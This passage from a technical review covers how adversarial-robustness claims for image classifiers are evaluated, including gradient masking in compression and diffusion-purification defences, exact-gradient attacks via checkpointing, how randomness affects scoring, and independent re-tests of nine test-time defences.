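| 4/255 | 78.92 | 79.22 |
| 8/255 | 79.18 | 78.74 |
| 16/255 | 77.84 | 76.58 |

The real gradient is no better than noise, and it is slightly worse at the two larger budgets. This alone would not prove masking, because the columns would also match if the classifier had no adversarial images inside the budget. The stand-in's 0.98% rules out that explanation.

The control also cannot detect partial masking. A gradient can easily outperform a random vector and still miss most of the adversarial images, so passing this test is weak evidence that an attack is effective.

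Räber and colleagues don't identify the operation that ruins the gradient. Rounding is a plausible cause, since compressors round their codes before storing them. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which optimises perturbations to survive JPEG, points out that rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere and so blocks backpropagation. It applies the same identity trick as BPDA, but only to the rounding step. If Hyperprior's gradient were exactly zero, PGD would stay at its random starting point, much as in the one-number example with tanh.

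The cause may lie in one implementation rather than in Hyperprior's design. Liang, Pun and Lin (2026), in *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, ran 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 through five undefended compressors, one of them a Hyperprior model. The classifiers behind them averaged 0.4% accuracy. If that average weights the compressors equally, accuracy with the Hyperprior model was at most 2%. The images and possibly the trained weights differ from those in *Keep It Real*, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 2% and 79%. It looks more like a difference in how the two implementations handle the backward pass.

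### Repeating JPEG up to fifty times

The same four researchers had earlier argued that compression is a much better defence when each image is compressed and rebuilt several times before classification (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025, *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*). They tested this on Imagenette, ten easy classes from ImageNet, using ten steps of PGD without a random start. At 8/255, a ResNet-50 behind JPEG had 21.1% accuracy with one round, 75.4% with three, 92.7% with five and 99.0% with fifty. Seven rounds of ELIC or HiFiC gave around 40%, and they couldn't run more because the gradients took up too much memory.

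Every attack in this white-box evaluation differentiated through every round, following the usual advice to attack the whole defence. But each extra round changed both the defence and the attack's gradient, so the experiment could not isolate which change caused the rise.

An appendix to *Keep It Real* varies the number of JPEG rounds in the deployed defence independently of the number of rounds the attack differentiates through. The images come from the full ImageNet, and the attack is PGD at 8/255. A dash marks a combination the paper does not report.

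| Rounds in the defence | No attack | Attack through 1 | Through 5 | Through 10 | Through 25 | Through 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.64 | – | – | – | 78.94 | – |
| 1 | 71.54 | 5.50 | – | – | 68.14 | – |
| 5 | 69.98 | – | – | – | 66.04 | – |
| 10 | 69.94 | 7.02 | 43.20 | 58.94 | 65.90 | – |
| 25 | 69.92 | – | – | – | 65.72 | – |
| 50 | 69.92 | 7.10 | 43.56 | 58.76 | 65.74 | 67.92 |

When the attack differentiates through all 50 rounds of the 50-round defence, the model keeps 67.92% accuracy, only 2 points below its clean accuracy, and the defence looks almost perfect. The same deployed model keeps 7.10% when the attack differentiates through a single round.

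With no defence, the classifier scores 78.94% on images perturbed by an attack that differentiated through 25 rounds of JPEG, less than 2 points below clean accuracy. On Imagenette, ordinary PGD at the same budget had cut an undefended ResNet-50 to 3.7%. The images from the 25-round attack are therefore nearly harmless even to an unprotected model, so the extra rounds of JPEG can't be credited with resisting them.

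The column for one-round attacks shows that the real benefit of repetition is tiny. Going from 1 round to 50 raises robust accuracy from 5.50% to 7.10% and lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 points. Räber and colleagues withdraw the earlier claim and attribute the apparent gain mainly to gradient masking.

Why should one round be such a good guide to fifty? A likely reason is that JPEG has little left to remove from an image it has already compressed. If a second pass changed nothing at all, then

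$$g(g(x)) = g(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(g^{50}(x)) = f(g(x))$$

and any image that fooled the one-round defence would fool the fifty-round one too. The attack's gradient doesn't enjoy the same simplification. It comes from a smooth approximation of JPEG, and multiplying fifty of that approximation's Jacobians can destroy a signal that survives one.

The winning attack here differentiates through only part of the procedure. Ignoring JPEG altogether works poorly, since an attack on the bare classifier leaves a one-round JPEG defence at 60.76% accuracy at this budget. Differentiating through all the rounds also works poorly. The evaluator therefore has to search over how much of the procedure to differentiate through, as with the intermediate gradients for equilibrium models.

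The choice of attack matters much less when a defence has only one internal step. Liang and colleagues tested a defence that nudges the image once, along a gradient that reduces the compressor's error, before compressing it. They attacked it by unrolling that step and by treating the step as the identity when computing the gradient. After 400 attack steps at 16/255, image quality was 25.00 decibels under the unrolled attack and 24.58 under the identity version, compared with 9.90 with no defence. Lower quality means a stronger attack, so the identity version was slightly stronger on average, and it didn't need second derivatives.

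### Whether realism is more than masking

*Keep It Real* argues that high-realism compressors are genuinely harder to attack. A compressor has high realism when its rebuilt images have nearly the same statistical distribution as natural photographs. Räber and colleagues think realism helps because the classifier sees the kind of image it was trained on, and because the texture the compressor invents covers up the perturbation.

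Their first argument against gradient masking is that the end-to-end attack is the strongest, or close to the strongest, on CRDR. If the true gradient were useless, an attack that avoided it should have won easily, as happened with Hyperprior. They also measured how jagged the loss is around attacked images. Its standard deviation was 0.334 for low-realism CRDR and 0.316 for high-realism CRDR, so the more robust high-realism version does not have the rougher loss surface. But both values are about six times the bare classifier's 0.054, which suggests that CRDR masks gradients to some extent at either setting.

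The longer attacks are the best evidence. These are end-to-end results for the ResNet-50, on 5,000 images:

| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 | 8.56 | 24.36 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 | 3.12 | 10.86 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 | 2.42 | 8.86 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 | 1.52 | 6.46 |

At 16/255, a 400-step attack reduced the accuracy of high-realism CRDR to 1.30%. Räber and colleagues reason that gradient masking does not depend on the budget, so an attack that succeeds at a large budget must have working gradients, and the accuracy left at smaller budgets is real. I am less sure that the remaining accuracy is real, because an attack with gradients good enough to find adversarial images when they are plentiful may still miss them when they are rare.

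The attacks had also not quite levelled off, as the accuracy of high-realism CRDR at 4/255 was still falling slowly between 200 steps (19.94%) and 400. Ten steps overstated it by about 17 points. The longer attack also reduces the advantage of realism from 20 points to 11.5. Part of the remaining gap reflects a difference in clean accuracy, which is 62.02% for the high-realism version and 46.14% for the low-realism version. However, high-realism CRDR keeps 31% of its clean accuracy after 400 steps, while low-realism CRDR keeps 17%, so realism still seems to help.

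The pattern is less consistent across different compressors. At 4/255, HiFiC's lowest accuracy is 11.83%, below the 16.43% of ELIC, which has no realism training. Most of these figures come from ten-step attacks, and longer attacks might change the ranking.

The appendix on repeated compression gives the clearest sign that CRDR's figures are still too high. When the defence runs CRDR several times, the best attack again differentiates through fewer rounds than the defence uses, and Räber and colleagues accept that some masking remains. They did not run a gradient-free attack such as Square, which would have been a useful check on the 19.22%.

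Realism also didn't help classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues put high-realism CRDR in front of eleven leading robust ImageNet models, and it lowered the accuracy of every one at every budget. At 4/255, accuracy fell by 3.9 to 6.0 points. They suggest that compression may remove features these models rely on, or that the models have adapted too closely to uncompressed ImageNet images and PGD noise, but they leave the question open.

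## Experiments on defences that clean the image by repeated denoising

Purification defences, like compression defences, rebuild the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. They use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, and repeat its cleaning step from tens of times to well over a thousand. The end-to-end attack is clearly the strongest attack on these defences, as long as its gradient is exact. For several years most evaluators didn't have enough computer memory to compute that gradient, and their approximations made the defences look much more robust than they were.

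### How a purifier works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which most later studies use as their test case. It relies on a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from images. DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ to the incoming image $x_a$:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\xi$$

The number $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. At the usual CIFAR-10 setting of 100 noise steps, the noise has a standard deviation about five times the 8/255 budget, so it swamps the perturbation. The network then removes the noise gradually. In a common version, each step computes

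$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\big(x_t - c_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big) + \sigma_t z_t$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the image, $z_t$ is a little fresh noise, and $\alpha_t$, $c_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are fixed numbers. The classifier labels the final image $x_0$ and needs no retraining.

More noise hides more of the perturbation but also destroys more of the image. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) raised the number of noise steps from 100 to 150 while keeping five denoising steps. Robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%.

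Energy-based purifiers work differently. A network assigns each image an energy $U(x)$, which is low for natural-looking images, and the defence moves the image downhill with some added noise:

$$x' = x - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x) + \eta z$$

This is called Langevin sampling. The best-known defence of this kind takes 1,500 such steps.

### Substitutes for the full gradient

Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate values of every layer until it has used them, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that ordinary backpropagation through an energy-based purifier ran out of GPU memory beyond 150 steps, a tenth of the number the defence uses.

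BPDA with the identity was the simplest way round the problem, because it needs no gradient through the purifier at all.

Nie and colleagues preferred the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process. It starts from the purified image and solves a second equation that retraces the path back to the noisy image, computing the gradient along the way. Memory use stays constant because the software reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them. They expected the result to match the true gradient closely if the solver's numerical error was small. When the error is larger, the retraced path drifts from the real one, and the attack evaluates each step's derivative at the wrong image.

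*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) proposed a surrogate process for computing the gradient. It replaces the long denoising run with a short one that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Ordinary backpropagation can handle the short run, and the evaluator tests the finished images on the full-length defence.

### Gradient checkpointing, step by step

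Checkpointing gives the exact gradient and saves memory by doing some of the work twice:

1. Run every denoising step forwards. After each one, save the current image and the random noise it used, and discard everything else.
2. Classify the purified image $x_0$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it, $g_0$.
3. Load the saved image $x_1$ and its noise, and repeat that single step with gradient tracking switched on. Multiply $g_0$ by the transpose of the step's Jacobian to get $g_1$.
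4. Discard the step's intermediate values and move to the next saved image.

Each backward step therefore applies the chain rule once:

$$g_t = \Big(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\top} g_{t-1}$$

Saving the noise is essential, because repeating a step with different noise would give the gradient of a different run. Du and colleagues checked their gradients against those from ordinary backpropagation, and the two agreed to within about one part in a million.

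They describe memory use as constant in the number of steps. Storage for the saved images does grow with each step, but a CIFAR-10 image and its noise take about 25 kilobytes, so 1,500 steps need only 37 megabytes. Running time roughly doubled in their test because every step runs forwards twice.

The attack is still slow. Li and colleagues used 200 attack steps with 20 random samples each on a purifier with 100 denoising steps, or 400,000 evaluations of the denoising network per image. Du and colleagues needed 18 minutes per image. The adjoint method took 23 minutes on the same hardware, while the surrogate process took about 4 minutes.

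### The evaluations of 2022 to 2024

The early figures are now mainly of historical interest. Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure using AutoAttack with adjoint gradients and reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also reported that the defence beat the adversarially trained classifiers of the time by up to 5.44 percentage points.

Lee and Kim then ran PGD with EOT against the same defence. Accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack with surrogate gradients left accuracy at 63.60%. Accuracy on a guided variant of DiffPure fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. For the purifier of Yoon and colleagues, which Croce and colleagues had re-tested in 2022, it fell from 66.91% to 33.48%.

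Their most telling check of the adjoint method used SODEF, the neural ODE defence, because there they could compute the full gradient directly. SODEF's underlying classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy. Adding SODEF seemed to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients, but accuracy was only 49.28% under the full gradient, so the defence had made the classifier less robust.

*DiffAttack* (2023), by Kang, Song and Li, split the denoising run into segments to save memory. Besides trying to cause a wrong label, the attack uses an extra loss term to try to push the intermediate images away from where they should be. DiffPure's reported accuracy under the attack was 46.88%. Du and colleagues argue that the method doesn't follow the true gradient of the classification loss, partly because of the extra term and partly because its version for DiffPure still uses the adjoint method.

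Li and colleagues combined checkpointing with a long attack and reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%. Doubling the random samples gave 45.64% and doubling the attack steps gave 46.16%, so the attack had levelled off. An earlier attack also used checkpointing but left accuracy at 53.52%, which Li and colleagues attribute to too few attack steps or random samples.

DiffBreak (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) includes an attack that limits how different the image looks, as measured by a perceptual similarity score called LPIPS. It uses broad, low-frequency changes that are hard for denoisers to remove. In tests for *TARO*, this attack cut the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The perturbations don't have to stay within 8/255, so that figure isn't comparable with the others.

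Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* by limiting DiffBreak to the same perceptual distance as their own pixel-bounded attack. DiffBreak then fooled DiffPure on 53.0% of images, and their attack fooled it on 63.6%.

### What exact gradients found in 2026

Du and colleagues attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images for 100 steps, averaging the gradient over 20 random purifications at each step, and saved the finished images. They then scored the defence separately, purifying each saved image 50 times and classifying it by the average result.

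DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy under BPDA and 42.75% under the attack with exact gradients. The exact-gradient attack was APGD, the PGD variant from AutoAttack, and ordinary PGD gave a similar 41.76%. With 510 images, the sampling error is about 4 points either way, far too small to explain the 43-point gap between BPDA and APGD.

The table lists DiffPure's accuracy in per cent from Lee and Kim (2023), Li and colleagues (2024) and Du and colleagues (2026).

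| Gradient used by the attack | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with the identity | 81.45 | 81.40 | 86.08 |
| Adjoint method | 74.38 | – | 91.67 |
| Shorter surrogate process | 46.84 | – | 50.59 |
| Exact, with checkpointing | – | 45.83 | 42.75 |

In the 2026 tests, the surrogate left accuracy about 8 points higher than the exact gradient, but took roughly a quarter of the running time. The adjoint method is far worse, and its reported figures are inconsistent. The 91.67% figure comes from only 100 images, whose clean accuracy was 93.33%, so the attack barely lowered it. Averaging over 50 runs can't explain the inconsistency, because a single run still gave 88.33%. Differences in the solver or in how each study counted a success are more likely causes.

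On ImageNet at 4/255, attacks using exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% with one classifier and 34% with another. Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% and 44.39%. The new figures come from 100 images, so each could easily be off by 8 or 9 points.

The energy-based defence lost much more accuracy. Hill, one of the three researchers, had helped to design it. Its original evaluation reported 54.90% accuracy under BPDA, and the 2026 tests gave between 49.80% and 55.10%, depending on the model version and the step-size rule. With exact gradients through all 1,500 steps, accuracy was 6.08%.

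That 6.08% belongs to a modified version of the defence, however. Each Langevin step contains the gradient of the energy, so an attacker who differentiates through it needs second derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial x'}{\partial x} = I - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2 U(x)$$

The original network uses leaky ReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, so $\nabla^2 U$ is also zero and only the identity $I$ remains. The "exact" gradient then equals the BPDA gradient. Du and colleagues therefore trained a new version with a smooth activation and ran the exact attack on that.

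They leave defences with non-smooth activations to future work. One option is to run the original network forwards and substitute the smooth activation in the backward pass. Another is to test the original network on adversarial images made against the smooth version. Since the two versions score much the same under BPDA, the original probably isn't much more robust than the smooth version.

### Why differentiating through everything works here

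On CNN-F the end-to-end attack often did worse than the first-pass attack, and on repeated JPEG it did worse than an attack through one round. On purifiers the end-to-end attack did better, and this difference has several likely causes.

Perturbations computed against the classifier alone have almost no effect once a purifier is placed in front of it. Wang and colleagues perturbed 500 photographs against an undefended ResNet-50 at 4/255, and every one fooled it. With DiffPure in front, only 6.0% did, barely above the 4.8% that DiffPure gets wrong without an attack. In CNN-F, a perturbation that damages the first pass often damages the final answer too, because later rounds reuse most of the same layers. A purifier, by contrast, masks the perturbation with noise before the classifier receives the image.

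The end-to-end gradient also remains usable across many denoising steps. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) fixed a diffusion purifier's random noise and measured how the purifier affected small random changes in the image. Over the full 100-step procedure, the changes shrank to 23% of their original size on average. This is a reduction of about 1.5% per step, which is too small to matter to PGD's sign steps.

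Li and colleagues found that taking more denoising steps did not make a purifier look more robust when it added no fresh noise while denoising. With the same amount of initial noise, robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 steps and 41.41% with one. If depth were hiding adversarial images, the longer run should have looked more robust, just as the apparent robustness of repeated JPEG rose steeply with the number of rounds. *DiffAttack* attributes the weakness of purifiers with short diffusion lengths partly to easier gradients, but a shorter diffusion length also means less noise, and Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the noise matters more.

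The networks in these purifiers are also smooth, except in the leaky-ReLU purifier. Du and colleagues point out that the diffusion model uses a smooth activation function, and the denoising formula has no gate like CNN-F's AdaReLU, which flips with the sign of another value. On the leaky-ReLU purifier, attacking with the exact gradient works no better than BPDA.

Training may also matter. Neither DiffPure nor the energy-based defence trains on adversarial images, so training could not favour weights that mislead the attack, as it probably did in the equilibrium model that never settled. The attacks were also much longer than those on CNN-F, which used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10. The exact attacks on DiffPure used 100 or 200 steps and averaged 20 gradients at each. This difference may explain some of the contrast with CNN-F.

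### Why BPDA fails on diffusion purifiers

BPDA relies on the assumption that a cleaned image resembles the original. In July 2026 Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing how different defences change an unattacked image. Blurring filters and JPEG changed it little, while diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes, so the identity is a poor substitute for their true derivative.

Measurements by Liu and Wei support this account. On CIFAR-10, purification increased the average Euclidean distance between the attacked images and the clean ones from 1.08 to 3.64.

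Wang and colleagues also compared BPDA with an attack that differentiates through a three-step surrogate denoiser. They used this surrogate to make the images for both attacks, then tested them on other defences at 4/255. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent.

| Defence tested | BPDA | Through the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| JPEG | 54.2 | 82.2 |
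| DiffPure | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff | 15.8 | 58.0 |
| MimicDiffusion | 48.6 | 80.8 |
| SSNI | 64.0 | 91.2 |

The last four are all diffusion purifiers, yet BPDA does better on SSNI than on JPEG, so the type of defence can't fully explain the results. These are also transfer results, so they partly reflect how closely each defence resembles the surrogate. The direct tests on CIFAR-10 are better evidence about DiffPure, and they show the same weakness.

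### How randomness changes the score

A purifier draws new noise on every run, so the classifier may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The defence's robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator counts such images.

Some evaluations record a success as soon as the attack sees one wrong answer. Suppose the purifier gets an image wrong in 5% of runs, and the attack checks that image 100 times. The chance of at least one error is

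$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

The evaluator then almost certainly counts the image as broken, although the defence will classify it correctly 19 times out of 20.

Du and colleagues re-scored DiffAttack's images with fresh noise. DiffPure's accuracy was 55.49% with one new run and 61.57% with the average of 50 runs, compared with the 46.88% first reported. The original test may have used different images, so the change in scoring may not explain the whole gap. For a second diffusion purifier, accuracy rose from 54.69% to 67.65%.

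Averaging over several runs tends to make an image reliably correct if most runs classify it correctly, and reliably wrong if most runs misclassify it. Going from one run to 50 therefore raised DiffPure's accuracy under the weak BPDA attack from 80.39% to 86.08%, but lowered it under the exact attack from 45.69% to 42.75%. The gap between the two attacks grew from 35 points to 43, even though the images were the same.

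Averaging also makes the measurement steadier. In three repeats on the same 60 images, single-run accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33%, while 50-run accuracy ranged from 55.00% to 58.33%. But a defence that averages 50 purifications is a different defence from one that purifies once, and it takes 50 times as much computation. For a system that purifies each image once, the relevant figure is 45.69%.

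An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly has a further advantage. If 30% of runs misclassify an image, ten submissions produce at least one error 97% of the time. Neither the single-run accuracy nor the 50-run accuracy measures how often this attacker succeeds.

Randomness also makes the usual gradient-free checks unreliable. Li and colleagues ran RayS, Square and SPSA on DiffPure with pictures of house numbers, and accuracy stayed above 92% under all three, compared with 93.93% on clean images. These attacks compare the model's outputs for slightly different images, and the purifier's noise distorts those comparisons. Checking for gradient masking by seeing whether a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one would therefore not have flagged a problem with DiffPure's early BPDA and adjoint figures.

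### Fixing the random seed

Liu and Wei removed the randomness by using the same noise in the attack and in the test. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a diffusion purifier had 71.9% accuracy under PGD with changing noise, 59.3% when EOT averaged the gradients, and 23.7% when the noise was fixed.

They describe EOT as a kind of transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against an average over many random draws and then faces a single new one. Perturbations made for two different seeds had a correlation of only 0.08. EOT perturbations had a higher but still low correlation of 0.17 with those made for the test seed.

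Liu and Wei attribute the difference between the random and fixed-seed results to gradient masking, which seems only partly right. Even with a better gradient, the attacker would not know which random numbers the defence will draw. An image that must fool most draws is harder to find than one that must fool a single known draw, so part of the difference is real protection for a system that keeps its noise secret. The EOT attack could also have been stronger, since Li and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a similar defence to 45.83%. Measured from that figure, fixing the noise lowers accuracy by about 22 points, compared with 36 in Liu and Wei's own tests.

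*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also gives the attacker the random draws. Liu and Wei cite its result as 16.8%. It concludes that these defences rely on randomness to evade attacks and cannot remove adversarial perturbations. Liu and Wei, however, regard their remaining 23.7% as genuine robustness and attribute it to the purifier squeezing nearby images closer together. They found that purifiers that squeeze more also keep more accuracy under the fixed-seed attack.

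Their fixed-seed figure for ImageNet, 29.5% at 4/255, is less reliable. They obtained it with BPDA, which is weak against diffusion purifiers for reasons unrelated to randomness, so exact gradients might lower it a lot.

### Purifiers trained on adversarial images

Li and colleagues' defence, ADBM, includes an adversarially trained purifier. They generate perturbations with three PGD steps against the purifier and classifier together, then fine-tune the purifier to remove them without changing the classifier's weights. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposes similar training for the diffusion model.

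Li and colleagues compared ADBM and DiffPure with adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10. They attacked the purifiers with exact-gradient PGD and EOT, and the classifiers with AutoAttack. In the third column, attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. In the last, the changes across the whole image could add up to at most 12, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Clean | Per-pixel budget | Total-change budget |
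|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 |
| Best adversarially trained classifier, per-pixel | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 |

Under the per-pixel budget, DiffPure is 28.5 points behind the best classifier, although the first evaluation had put it ahead of the classifiers that existed then. ADBM's extra training recovers 5.5 of those points. Both purifiers do far better under the total-change budget, which the classifier was not trained for.

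More recent purifiers take fewer steps, which makes them easier to test. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, use 29 steps on ImageNet, few enough to backpropagate through the whole procedure. They report 44.23% accuracy at 4/255, a record for diffusion purifiers, and attribute it to much higher noise levels. However, they measured this with AutoAttack. In Lee and Kim's test on CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD with EOT.

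## Independent re-tests of nine defences that compute at test time

Most of the robustness figures so far come from the defences' own designers, who have little incentive to look for attacks that break them. In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-tested nine recent defences that run an optimisation or some other iterative procedure on each test image. All nine were less robust than reported. Five of them had been added to a classifier that was already robust. None of those five made the classifier more robust, and four made it slightly less so.

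### The static model as the baseline

Six of the nine defences adjust the image before an ordinary classifier labels it, much as the purifiers do. The others add a correction step to a specially trained classifier, adjust the classifier's activations, or pass its features through a neural ODE. Croce and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10, mostly on 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for all but one defence. They assumed a white-box attacker who also knew the weights of any auxiliary network.

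They also measured the robust accuracy of each static model. A defence with 61% robust accuracy looks strong until one learns that its classifier has 63% without it. The number that matters is the gain,

$$G = R_{\text{defence}} - R_{\text{static}}$$

Both terms are upper bounds, so the measured gain is too large whenever the attack on the defence misses more adversarial images than the attack on the static model.

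In the table, accuracies are in per cent, and inference time is a multiple of the static model's.

| Defence | Inference time | Attack behind the re-tested figure | Reported | Re-tested | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF (neural ODE) | 2× | Transfer from the static model | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Closed-loop control | 59× | APGD with BPDA | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Hedge Defense | 46× | Transfer, including from a shorter version | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
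| Anti-adversary | 8× | RayS | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| SOAP (self-supervised purifier) | 518× | APGD with BPDA, averaged gradients | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| ATLD with image correction | 4× | APGD through the correction | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| AID-Purifier | 40× | APGD with BPDA | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Contrastive purifier | 407× | APGD with BPDA and EOT | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Score-based purifier (ADP) | 176× | APGD with EOT | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

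Unlike the other defences, closed-loop control was tested at a budget of 2/255. Its designers claimed 50% robust accuracy at that budget, but Croce and colleagues got 34.5% when they repeated the original kind of attack on their own copy of the defence.

Only ADP produces a large gain, from 0 to 33.7%. It takes 176 times the computation, and several adversarially trained classifiers in the last column do much better without any test-time procedure.

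### When perturbing the static model was enough

SODEF's neural ODE is meant to settle at the same point from nearby starting states. Its designers reported that it raised accuracy under attack by about 4 points over a TRADES classifier alone. Croce and colleagues ignored the ODE when making their perturbations, running 100 steps of APGD on the TRADES classifier with each of three losses. They counted an image as broken if any of the resulting versions fooled SODEF. SODEF's accuracy under this attack was 52.2%, slightly below that of the classifier alone.

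A larger classifier gave the same result. It had 66.56% robust accuracy alone and a reported 71.28% with SODEF, but the transfer attack reduced the combination to 65.02%. The figure fell to 64.20% when an image counted as broken if either the transfer attack or AutoAttack succeeded.

The transfer attack showed that the claim was false but did not establish SODEF's true robustness. Lee and Kim's full-gradient attack later reduced robust accuracy by about 3 more points on the smaller model. In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) added SODEF to a different robust classifier, and its accuracy under AutoAttack also fell, from 59.53% to 57.23%.

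### How AutoAttack spoils transfer tests

SODEF's designers had also run a transfer attack with AutoAttack, which seemed to confirm the gain. But by default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the model under attack or when that model already misclassifies the image. This is harmless if the evaluator scores the same model, but in a transfer test the evaluator feeds those clean images to the defence and counts the results as robust accuracy.

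AutoAttack failed on SODEF's static classifier for 53.9% of images, so at least that share reached SODEF unperturbed. SODEF presumably classifies nearly all of those correctly, so its measured accuracy could hardly fall below 54%, however fragile it was. A test like this can therefore almost never reveal that a defence has weakened its static model.

The remedy is to keep the perturbation that raised the loss most, even if it didn't fool the static model. An image that the static model only just gets right may well fool the defence. The two procedures gave quite different figures for three defences:

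| Defence | AutoAttack's default output | Highest-loss images |
|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| Hedge Defense | 69.2 | 65.9 |
| Contrastive purifier | 67.0 | 63.9 |

Another weakness of AutoAttack here is that once it has caused a wrong answer, it doesn't try to raise the classifier's confidence in that answer, so a defence may easily correct such images.

The original contrastive purifier paper reported 67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack and 64.64% under 50 steps of PGD. The Hedge Defense paper also reported that PGD was the more effective attack. These results were a warning sign, because AutoAttack combines several attacks with many restarts and should be at least as effective as plain PGD.

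### Defences that fell to attacks on the whole procedure

AID-Purifier uses a second network, trained to tell perturbed images from clean ones, and changes each image in ten steps until that network judges it clean. Transfer made it look useful and a direct attack with BPDA made it look harmful:

| Dataset and budget | With AID-Purifier, transfer | With AID-Purifier, direct | Static model alone |
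|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.0 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 32.3 | 18.2 | 23.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers), 12/255 | 62.0 | 29.1 | 10.5 |

The defence seems to help on house numbers only because the static model is so weak. Standard adversarial training can produce a classifier with more than 40% robust accuracy on the same data. A longer attack, with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, reduced robust accuracy from 29.1% to 25.0%.

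The AID-Purifier paper had already tested an attack that used knowledge of the second network, maximising a mixture of the classification loss and that network's output. It did no better than the attack that ignored the defence. When extra information doesn't help an attacker, the usual reason is a poorly chosen objective.

Closed-loop control adds a correction $u_i$ to the output of each layer, and chooses the corrections by gradient descent so that the activations resemble those of ordinary images. Its designers thought an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because differentiating through the optimisation was too difficult. Croce and colleagues didn't differentiate through it. They let the defence find its corrections $u^*$, then held them fixed while computing the gradient:

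$$\nabla_x L\big(f(x;\,u^*(x)),\,y\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_x L\big(f(x;\,u),\,y\big)\Big|_{u=u^*(x)}$$

The attack recomputes $u^*$ at every step, so it follows the defence's actual output, but it ignores how the image influences the corrections. With this gradient, accuracy under the same 20-step PGD attack fell from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD reduced it to 5.6%. The designers' code lacked trained weights and documentation for some settings, so these results are for a copy that Croce and colleagues trained themselves.

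The contrastive purifier takes 40 steps to make differently altered views of an image agree in a learned feature space. Accuracy was 63.9% on transferred APGD images. A direct attack with BPDA and 16 random samples per step reduced accuracy to 58.4%, and fixing the random seed lowered it to 56.4%. The defence compares each image with others in its batch, and the re-test used batches of 50 instead of 512 to fit on one graphics card. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller batches may have weakened the defence, although their transfer results closely matched the original ones.

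Only two of the nine re-tested figures come from gradients that pass through the test-time procedure. One is for ATLD, whose correction is a single differentiable step, so ordinary backpropagation works. Its designers had relied on transferred adversarial images to test it, and images made on ATLD's own static model had fooled it less often than images made on an unrelated model. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign of gradient masking in the static model and ran APGD with 100 restarts. Accuracy fell from the reported 65.07% to 12.6%.

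The other was ADP, which adds noise, takes ten denoising steps, and averages the classifier's output over ten such runs. Its designers had tested it with BPDA, although every step was an ordinary pass through a network. Ten steps of APGD, each averaging 200 random gradients, cut accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%. A year later, Lee and Kim got almost the same figure, 33.48%, with a different attack.

### A shorter stand-in and averaged gradients

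Hedge Defense perturbs the incoming image for 20 steps to raise the classifier's loss summed over every class. It relies on wrong predictions being less stable than right ones, so that the perturbation changes them first. Most of its original evaluation used transferred adversarial images. An attack on the full defence needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes for every gradient, not counting any averaging over the random starting point.

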